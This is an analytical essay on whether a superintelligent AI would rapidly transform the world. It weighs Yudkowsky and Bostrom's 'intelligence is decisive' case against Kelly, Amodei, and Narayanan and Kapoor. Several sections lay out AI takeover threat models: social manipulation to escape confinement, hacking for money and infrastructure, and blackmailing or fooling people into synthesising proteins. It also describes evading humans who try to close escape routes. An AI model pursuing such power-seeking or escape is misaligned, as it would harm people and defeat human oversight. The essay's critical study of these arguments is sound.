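# Whether a Sufficiently Intelligent System Would Rapidly Reshape the World

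## The claim and the words it depends on

Many forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would rapidly reshape the world. People who expect AI to cure most diseases within a decade rely on this claim, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Many critics of both groups accept that a very intelligent system could exist but doubt that it would have such large effects.

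The claim runs several steps together. It is really a chain of four links:

1. A system gains capability: it can do things that earlier systems, or people, could not.
2. That capability yields a plan or an invention.
3. Someone or something acts on the plan or builds the invention.
4. The results spread until the world is visibly different.

Any link can fail while the others hold. A sound plan for ending a famine could sit unread in a ministry. A machine that works could stay a curiosity because nobody can afford it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketches a failure near the start of the chain. Engineers build AI on the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and life goes on mostly as before, because the easy discoveries are gone and millions of such minds get only a little more done than one. (Yudkowsky himself argues for a very different outcome.)

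Uncertainty also compounds along the chain. Someone who gives each of the last three links an 80 per cent chance, assuming the links before it held, should give all three together only about 51 per cent. A decent reply is that a clever system can pick plans that need few resources and spread quickly, so the later links may be close to certain once the early ones hold. Much of the disagreement is about how much choice of plans such a system would have.

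### Intelligence, capability and power

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent sends actions to its environment, the environment sends back observations and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces the idea back to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000.

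Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with a game. Someone tosses two coins, a player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds, and a genius does no better than anyone else who has worked that out. Being smarter makes a large difference if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, because a player who notices the bias will switch to "two" and win 81 per cent of the rounds, while a player who sticks with "one" will win 18 per cent.

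Those two games differ in what Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". The phrase means how much more someone achieves when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. Jones (2025) takes the phrase from Amodei and builds an economic model of it in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success at reaching goals ranks agents that face the same environments with the same actions open to them. It does not rank a brilliant agent with hardly any actions open to it against a mediocre one with an army. If we ignored this restriction, the claim would be true by definition, because more intelligence would just mean more success.

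Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus its experience, into skill at tasks it could not have known in advance. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill by itself is little proof of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce as much of it as he likes. Chollet therefore separates the system that learns from the program it produces. A procedure that can train networks for many different games is an intelligent system in his sense, and the finished network for one game is a "skill program", a frozen copy of the ability at that point. People confuse the two because they go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to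 learn it, but the same inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in another way. Chollet offers this definition to help researchers build better tests, not as the only correct one.

Capability is simply what a system can do when tested on a given task. Most AI tests measure capability, so claims about intelligence based on them are inferences. Chollet's worry matters here because the second link of the chain requires plans and inventions that nobody has produced before, and stored skill helps least with those. A working sense of intelligence that covers both definitions is the ability to learn, reason and find ways to reach goals across many kinds of problem.

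Intelligence, capability, agency and consciousness are all different from power, which is the ability to change the outside world. Suppose the best chemist alive is locked in a cell with no post and no visitors. She is still intelligent enough to design, in her head, a battery that would cost a tenth of the usual price, and an examiner who got into the cell would find her still capable. She has agency because she pursues goals through her own actions over time and adjusts when something fails. She keeps fit, rations her paper and tries the door. She is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be her. But she has no power, because she can't change anything outside the cell. Legg and Hutter consider a similar case, an agent that has intelligence but no objective to apply it to, or no wish to affect its surroundings, and conclude that its intelligence would be "of no practical consequence".

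If the chemist can pass notes, her position improves gradually. She still needs a guard to carry the note, a manufacturer to believe it, and someone to pay for the factory. Power depends on resources, access, tools and other people's cooperation as well as intelligence. People can also hold power with very little intelligence, as many hereditary kings have.

A system can also have agency without consciousness. The British mathematician Irving John Good considered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. A missile tracks its target and corrects its course, but presumably feels nothing. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence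 in humans and machines* (2022) treats the connection between intelligence and consciousness as something that needs an argument, and adopts Chollet's definition of intelligence, which does not involve feeling.

### Good's argument and the two questions in it

Most accounts trace the claim about AI to Good, though it has older roots. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The widely quoted passage comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965.

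Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

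Here Good moves from one question to another without distinguishing them. The first is whether an AI would make itself or its successors smarter. This is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. The second is whether being smarter changes the world. Someone could answer yes to either question and no to the other.

Yudkowsky insists on distinguishing an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. His example is an economy modelled by the economist Robin Hanson, in which owners of computers can run copies of human minds as workers. Output doubles in a matter of months, yet no mind in the model is smarter than an existing person. The world would change enormously without an intelligence explosion. Intelligence could also grow without changing the world, as it would if the chemist became wiser every day in her cell.

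In Yudkowsky's most dramatic scenario, the answer to both is yes. An AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals computing power until it is far more intelligent. Then it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom proteins, and uses the products to build molecular factories. The scenario moves from the first claim to the second at the email. Everything up to that point can happen inside computers, but then a laboratory has to fill the order and the proteins have to behave as predicted, and no amount of earlier self-improvement settles whether they will.

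Good's 1962 essay describes in more detail how he expected the second half to go. He reasoned that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could, at many times the expense, build one with that of a baby, and for a little more money reach "the baby Newton". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had, and medicine would advance greatly every month. He guessed 1978 as the date.

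He left a striking amount to people. The machines in the essay offer political and economic "suggestions", which he wrote would be effective if they were sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was joking, but he was also conceding the third link, that an adviser needs someone who listens. An associate editor of the volume added a note saying that some scientific problems might be so stubborn that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The example in the note, psychical research, has not aged well, but the doubt has held up better.

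### How large a change, and how fast

The phrase "transform society" is vague. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced a comparison that has lasted. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky set aside whether such AI would be conscious. It also doesn't have to be superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans in practically every cognitive field, because great strength in a few important fields might be enough.

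This definition sets a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

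Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, based on what AI is able to do. One way to meet it is to be capable of the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. This test describes a capable system, whereas the broad definition's comparison with the industrial revolution describes the changed world that might result. Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, but that anything meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the broad one, which his critics dispute.

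*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raised a different complaint, that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Jones counts AI as transformative when it makes progress on some outcome ten times faster, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth to something like 10 to 20 times its pre-1700 rate. The outcome can be as narrow as survival with one heart ailment or as broad as the productivity of a whole economy. The test is usable, but it is easier to pass in one field than in all of them, and ten times faster progress in software design alone would hardly count as a reshaped world.

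A tenfold increase in the growth rate of the whole economy would be drastic. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years and is a third larger after a decade. At 30 per cent, it doubles in under three years and reaches almost fourteen times its starting size after a decade.

Karnofsky's definition specifies the size of the transition but not its speed, so a transition as large as the industrial revolution would satisfy it even if it took a century to arrive. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) restates the definition but adds that the transition would happen "over a much shorter time period", which is a further claim and needs its own evidence. Someone can believe that AI will matter as much as steam power did, but over forty years, and reject the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would *rapidly* reshape the world. The word "rapidly"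 is a meaningful condition only if it means within a few years of the system's arrival, too soon for a country to retrain its workforce or rebuild its power grid, both of which it would have time to do over decades.

How rapid a change is also depends on what counts as its end point. Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, but Muehlhauser explains that this meant the impact might be more or less "locked in" by then, not necessarily that it would have fully occurred. Such a claim could be true for years before anyone could check it, so it is a poor substitute for a claim about visible change.

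### Three positions

People who accept that AI systems will become very capable still disagree about whether those systems would rapidly reshape the world. Some think intelligence is the decisive resource, because a sufficiently intelligent system will find, earn or invent whatever else it needs. Others think intelligence is one input among several, so the need for experiments, materials, data and time will still limit the pace of change, however intelligent the system is. A third group thinks societies, rather than individual minds, have the power to transform the world, because inventions draw on knowledge built up over generations and change little until millions of people adopt them.

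Each position implies something different about the chemist in her cell. If intelligence is decisive, she wins over the guard by the end of the week. If it is one input among several, she is held back because she has never tested the battery. If societies transform the world, the relevant questions are who taught her chemistry and who will build the factory.

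## The case that intelligence is the decisive resource

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed most of the case that intelligence is the decisive resource. Yudkowsky first made it in an essay, *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), and then more technically in his 2013 report on the intelligence explosion. Bostrom devoted a chapter to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later presented it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title is their conclusion.

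The case rests on five premises:

1. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence.
2. There is a lot of room for minds more intelligent than any human.
3. A lack of money, tools or allies is itself a problem, and intelligence is what solves problems.
4. A mind that runs on computers can also think fast, copy itself and share its skills perfectly.
5. A system with goals would use all of this to reach them.

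If all five premises hold, a sufficiently intelligent system could start with very little and still gain whatever power it needed. The argument depends most on the third premise, because it links intelligence to power.

### Support for the premises

In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines someone watching life on Earth five million years ago. The successful animals have claws, shells or venom, and our ancestors have none of these. Their bodies can't produce steel or get hot enough to melt metal, and their fingers are far too big to handle DNA. A sensible observer would have ruled out nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, and would have been wrong because they considered what the animals' bodies could do and ignored what the animals could work out. Yudkowsky thinks people repeat this mistake when they say that an AI without a robot body could do nothing interesting over the internet.

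Bostrom also attributes human dominance to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties. But he adds that greater intelligence helped by letting people pass on culture, so knowledge built up over generations. The first premise is therefore safe as a claim about the species over a very long time, but much less safe as a claim about what one very clever human, or one chimpanzee with a human brain, could have done alone.

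Yudkowsky supports the second premise by pointing to how badly humans perform tasks they did not evolve to do. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers.

Yudkowsky also makes a less familiar argument from the energy the brain uses, which in humans is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let a brain do the same thinking with slightly less energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, brains would have shrunk over the generations and bodies would have used the savings for something else, such as a better immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that each improvement in how the brain worked made still more thinking worth the energy. This is evidence that the marginal returns to intelligence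 held up over that period. But those returns were in surviving offspring, among animals that competed mostly with each other, and Yudkowsky grants that the argument gives almost no guide to their size.

No one knows how far intelligence can exceed the human level. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be smarter than us in the way an average person is smarter than a beetle or a worm, rather than the way a genius is smarter than an average person. He also admits that no existing scale would help, because even if we knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

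The third premise is a reply to people who say that intelligence isn't enough because an AI would also need guns, money or charisma. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence produces all three. He complains that critics call intelligence no match for a gun "as if guns had grown on trees", when humans invented them. Humans also invented money, and charisma comes from the brain.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", argues in economic terms that an intelligent agent would look for a way around each obstacle and invest wherever it expected the highest return. If slow instruments held it up, building faster ones would become its best investment. He contrasts such an agent with the uranium in the first nuclear reactor, which physicists controlled with neutron-absorbing rods that the uranium could not plan a way around. He adds that most laboratories shut at night so that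 researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits their progress more than equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists, who are short of equipment, schedule every minute of its use.

The observation about laboratories holds only while people do the thinking. If researchers thought a thousand times faster, most laboratories would run short of equipment too. Yudkowsky accepts that building instruments takes longer than rewriting software, so a fast thinker might spend much of its time waiting.

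Another objection, from Dwarkesh Patel's *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), is that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defenders of the premise can answer that humans are so close in intelligence that luck and position decide who wins among them, but that a gap as large as the one between humans and mice is decisive. That answer works only if the gap between people and the AI is also very large, so the third premise depends on the second.

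The fourth premise is that such a system would also have advantages no human has had. Neurons fire around a hundred times a second, which limits how many mental steps a person can take in sequence. Yudkowsky calculates that a conversation running without pause for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 performs a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

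Yudkowsky illustrates the advantage of copying with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played "The World" over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky argues that the World Team's members could only talk to one another, whereas a team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill into every member. The example is weaker than it looks because Kasparov was reading the team's forum during the game, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote, and the team still played far better than its best individual members would have.

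The fifth premise is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire power. Whether an AI's goal was a galaxy full of happy people or one full of giant cheesecakes, matter, energy and more intelligence would help it. The premise applies only to systems that pursue goals, and Bostrom himself warns that saying a system could do something is different from saying it would.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

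No one could infer from a test score what a superintelligence could do, so Bostrom lists six strategically important tasks. A system that excels enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills involved | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | More intelligence, and through it any missing skill |
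| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, ways past intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technologies | Weapons, surveillance, space colonisation |
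| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Wealth, and the hardware and services it buys |

A system that lacks some of these skills can use the ones it has to get the rest. Intelligence amplification is the most direct way, since a system that can improve its own mind can build whatever skill it is missing. A system skilled at strategy could arrange for human programmers to concentrate on improving it. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, suggested that a system skilled at manipulation could recruit AI researchers, and that one with plenty of money and ordinary social skills probably could too. It could get the money by hacking or doing paid work.

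Bostrom thinks the system would need very little physical help at first. He writes that its "power resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough until it could build its own machines.

By Bostrom's definition, however, a system has the superpower of economic productivity, technology research or intelligence amplification only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Unsurprisingly, an agent able to outproduce the world economy could buy whatever else it wanted. The doubtful step is the earlier one, from outdoing every individual engineer to outdoing all engineers together. Trading one superpower for another doesn't explain that step, so Bostrom relies on rapid self-improvement.

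### From an email to a molecular factory

In a 2013 scenario, Yudkowsky tries to show how a system with no body could get one. An AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories, and the scenario ends in molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things at the scale of molecules. Bostrom divides the scenario into five steps, each of which depends on something outside the system.

| Step | What happens | What it needs from outside |
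|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI works out which DNA sequences will yield proteins that do particular jobs | Computing power and enough existing data about proteins |
| 2 | It emails the sequences to laboratories that work to order | A means of payment, a laboratory that accepts the order, and days for production and delivery |
| 3 | It pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the vials | A person who complies and does it correctly, with nobody stepping in |
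| 4 | The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as vibrations from a speaker | Chemistry that behaves as the AI calculated |
| 5 | The crude machine builds better machines, which build better ones still | Materials, energy, time, and physical laws that allow such machines |

The second and third steps are the easiest to believe. They require no more than human-level intelligence, as Bostrom says, and strangers persuade people to do foolish things online every day. If one laboratory or accomplice refuses, the AI can try another.

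The last two steps are harder because persuasion doesn't change how a protein folds. If the first design fails, the AI has to find out why, which probably means placing another order and waiting again. Some laboratories in 2013 advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. At that rate, one successful round takes three days and a hundred rounds in sequence take ten months. The AI could shorten this by testing many designs at once, but only where one test doesn't depend on the result of another. Yudkowsky jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins. Thinking faster would not make the laboratory deliver them any sooner.

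He also argues that if pure thought can solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology is "liable to follow very soon thereafter". That is a separate claim, because predicting a protein's shape, designing a protein to do a job, and getting many such proteins to work together as a factory are three different tasks.

Yudkowsky concedes that even a superintelligence might take a while to build advanced tools in the thirteenth century. He thinks a long delay is less plausible now that the world has protein synthesis, extremely fast cameras and huge stores of data. This is reasonable, but it implies that the outcome depends on the surrounding technology as well as on the system's intelligence.

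### One open route

Neither author's argument depends much on the details of his scenario. Yudkowsky mentions that the AI might instead use atomic force microscopes, which have extremely fine tips, to build small structures that build further ones, or might find something smarter and faster. Bostrom says that any scenario people can describe sets, at best, a lower bound on how quickly a superintelligence could act, because it would probably think of a better plan. Both expect the AI to win even though they can't predict how, as one expects a strong chess program to win without knowing what moves it will make.

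This is why a short list of limits doesn't reassure them. A sceptic who proves that the protein plan would fail has ruled out one plan, but the planner needs only one that works. The sceptic also can't list every possible plan, since a smarter mind would "selectively seek out and exploit" possibilities in the gaps in human knowledge, as Yudkowsky puts it.

A planner with many possible routes to a goal can have a high chance of success even if each route is unlikely to be open. If there are twenty independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is about 88 per cent. Adding more such routes raises that chance further.

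That result depends almost entirely on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that all twenty routes pass through one difficult step, which has a 20 per cent chance of being possible, and that if it is possible, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Any single route still has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 20 per cent. Adding a thousand more routes through the same step would not raise it above 20 per cent. If the routes share a step like this, a sceptic can argue that the step is impossible instead of ruling out each route separately.

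The protein plan and the microscope plan both need molecular machines that can build better molecular machines. If such machines are impossible, or take decades to develop, both plans fail. Neither plan would then set a lower bound on what such a system could do, because a lower bound has to come from a plan that works.

Bostrom mentions other routes that avoid that step, including hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets and hacking into existing weapons. These would fail for different reasons, so the planner's arithmetic has some force here. But he says they may be "unnecessarily slow" compared with building machines that work at molecular speed. A system that acts through elections and markets has to wait for voters and traders. It might gain a great deal of power that way, but without molecular manufacturing the case for *rapid* change loses much of its support.

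The inference is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. Seizing control may take only one successful plan, while curing most diseases takes many separate successes, since a cure for malaria does nothing for Alzheimer's. Yudkowsky answers in *The Power of Intelligence* that one "trick", intelligence, cured smallpox, built aeroplanes and tamed fire. Intelligence did achieve all of these, but each took its own long series of trials.

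People can also block a planner's options while it is still looking for them. A company that discovers a fraud can change its rules, and a government that notices an AI trying to escape can seize its computers. A plan that needs secrecy may allow only a few failures before someone responds. Bostrom's conclusion is conditional on this point, since he expects a superintelligence to reshape the Earth's resources to suit its goals at least if it has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

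Whether the first superintelligent system would have peers depends on how far ahead it gets. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and found that the leader was between one month and five years ahead of the nearest follower. A lead of a few months would be enough if a system went from human level to superintelligence in weeks, but would matter little if that took decades. If it took months or years, the outcome would depend largely on whether progress accelerated. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to reach the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. With a six-month lead, the project would reach superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began to drive most of its own improvement.

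Robin Hanson has long disputed the idea of a single leader, including in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the alternative, as Yudkowsky describes it, many AI projects trade improvements, and nobody solves 90 per cent of the protein problem before somebody else has solved 88 per cent. He still expects one system to pull ahead, mostly because he expects very large returns to self-improvement. But Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs persuaded him that the alternative was "not completely unthinkable". In that world, several systems would find an open route at about the same time, and some of them might be working for the people trying to close it.

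## The case that intelligence is one input among several

Writers who hold this view accept that AI may become far more capable, and most expect it to matter a great deal. But they think intelligence achieves little without experiments, materials, money, permission and time, and that more intelligence doesn't automatically supply these. They disagree widely about how fast the world would change. Dario Amodei expects up to a century of medical progress within ten years, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's main effects to take decades.

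### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against an early version of the protein scenario in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly accepts that such an AI is possible and that it would speed up science, but he thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that anyone who thinks about a problem cleverly enough can solve it. Ageing is one of his main examples. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell could run much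 faster, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which can't be sped up in the same way.

Kelly claims that the necessary data is missing and that collecting it takes time. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to his post, disputes both claims.

The reply about missing data is that people could have made some discoveries much earlier than they did. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 interlocking bronze gears, and nobody made anything similarly complex for more than 1,400 years. Today's data may likewise contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. This is a good argument that some discoveries require only more thought, but it doesn't show that a treatment for ageing is one of them.

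*Think Twice* gives another, less convincing example. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds about 168 bits of information. The paper infers that scientific breakthroughs might also need surprisingly little data. But the participants already knew Napoleon's face, so they only needed enough detail to pick him out from the faces they remembered. Researchers studying ageing can't do the same, because nobody knows the answer yet.

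*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. One machine tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A more intelligent system might also learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to discover.

The reply's historical evidence is the Second World War, when scientists supposedly produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. The list overstates wartime progress, since Britain had working radar stations before the war. The explanation given for this progress is more money, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration, which fits poorly with the view that intelligence is decisive. An AI with a large budget and a million copies could reproduce all of these conditions,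 but the example provides little evidence about what greater intelligence would add.

The reply's best point is that medicine may not need to fully understand ageing, because a treatment that cleared damage from the body faster than it built up would be enough. That could save a lot of research, but doctors would still have to find out whether treated people lived longer. Amodei, who thinks AI could help double the human lifespan, admits in a footnote that researchers might succeed within his 5 to 10 years and not know it yet. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment without waiting for people to die, but someone would have to show that the markers predict lifespan.

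### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei tries to estimate how much these delays matter. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for weeks, and can operate anything a person can operate through a computer, including laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

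Amodei rejects both the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that it would add very little. He borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. He names five things that could similarly limit the benefit of more intelligence.

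| Limit | Example | How intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | New methods that replace animal experiments with tests in a dish |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Helping to build a bigger accelerator |
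| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under each other's gravity | Tools that measure or control a complex system directly, though prediction barely improves |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments slow down useful changes | Better clinical trials, or new places to hold them with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

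Intrinsic complexity severely limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, making the initial measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days.

The third column of the table contains Amodei's main concession to those who think intelligence is decisive. He expects the other factors to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but thinks intelligent systems will increasingly find ways around them. He is more cautious than Yudkowsky about the pace, because workarounds such as building an accelerator or reforming clinical trials also take time in the outside world.

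#### The forecast for biology

Amodei, who used to work in biology, thinks most progress in the field follows from a few powerful tools and ideas. An example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He estimates that scientists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these drive more than half of all progress in biology. He then argues that AI could make them arrive at least ten times faster, for four reasons:

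- The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Small, neglected projects often succeed, so large budgets can't be the main cause.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many teams can work on them at once.

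If he is right, biologists will make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks they could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, and double the human lifespan to 150 years.

Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one, even though the first is at least as fast on average. Both positions follow from his view of experiments. More researchers can pursue more projects in parallel, so total progress can grow enormously. But each project still needs a certain number of rounds of building and testing, which take up the first few years however many researchers there are.

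Amodei argues that clinical trials, an apparent obstacle to the forecast, are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half the size, so a drug that works very well needs a much smaller trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, for example, in about nine months.

Amodei himself says that his estimate of a tenfold speedup is a guess. His evidence about researchers also has another possible explanation, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better students and more attention for the next. The history of CRISPR is stronger evidence, but nobody knows how many similar discoveries are left.

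Still, this middle position implies very fast change. Jones counts AI as transformative at a tenfold speedup, which Amodei predicts with confidence only for biology and neuroscience. Amodei is less sure about economies, where corruption and weak institutions hinder progress. He guesses that about half of the health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and calls 20 per cent annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario".

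Amodei's 2026 essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. But the definition describes what the system could do, so repeating it adds no evidence about how quickly biology would advance.

### AI as a normal technology

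Narayanan and Kapoor forecast much slower change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to change society as those did, over decades, while people build products and institutions adapt to them.

The process by which AI changes the economy can be divided into three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through the economy, which often requires firms, habits and laws to change. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a company creates a better language model, someone uses it to build a legal research tool, and law firms adopt the tool. Even after a breakthrough in the model, people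 still have to build products with it and adopt them.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that improved through practice to show how slow innovation can be. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, and developers could not let the cars make millions of them.

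Another of their examples is a tool made by Epic, a hospital software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use for an early warning. A more intelligent designer might have caught this error, so the case is weaker evidence than the self-driving cars are for a limit outside the AI.

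New technologies also take time to spread. Factories, for example, took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Five months after the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to correct some misreadings. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep improving quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether they are right. Checking their forecast requires looking at what people and firms do with AI rather than at test scores. When critics asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025".

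#### Capability, power and "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, and they replace it with capability and power. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power, enough to alter the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to better knowledge and tools. Yudkowsky credits the same success to the human brain. Both explanations contain some truth, since chimpanzees never built power stations and people had modern brains long before they built any.

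Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent, partly because no single scale ranks the intelligence of different species. They also argue that humans use tools, including AI, so the comparison that matters is between an AI and people working with AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

"Incoherent" seems too strong. The usual definition compares a system with the best unaided humans, which is easy enough to understand even if Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a different comparison. Their own comparison also doesn't always favour people. They acknowledge that in chess, a person paired with a strong program can hardly do better than play its moves. They expect few real-world tasks to be like this, partly because some error is unavoidable in tasks such as forecasting elections, however good the forecaster.

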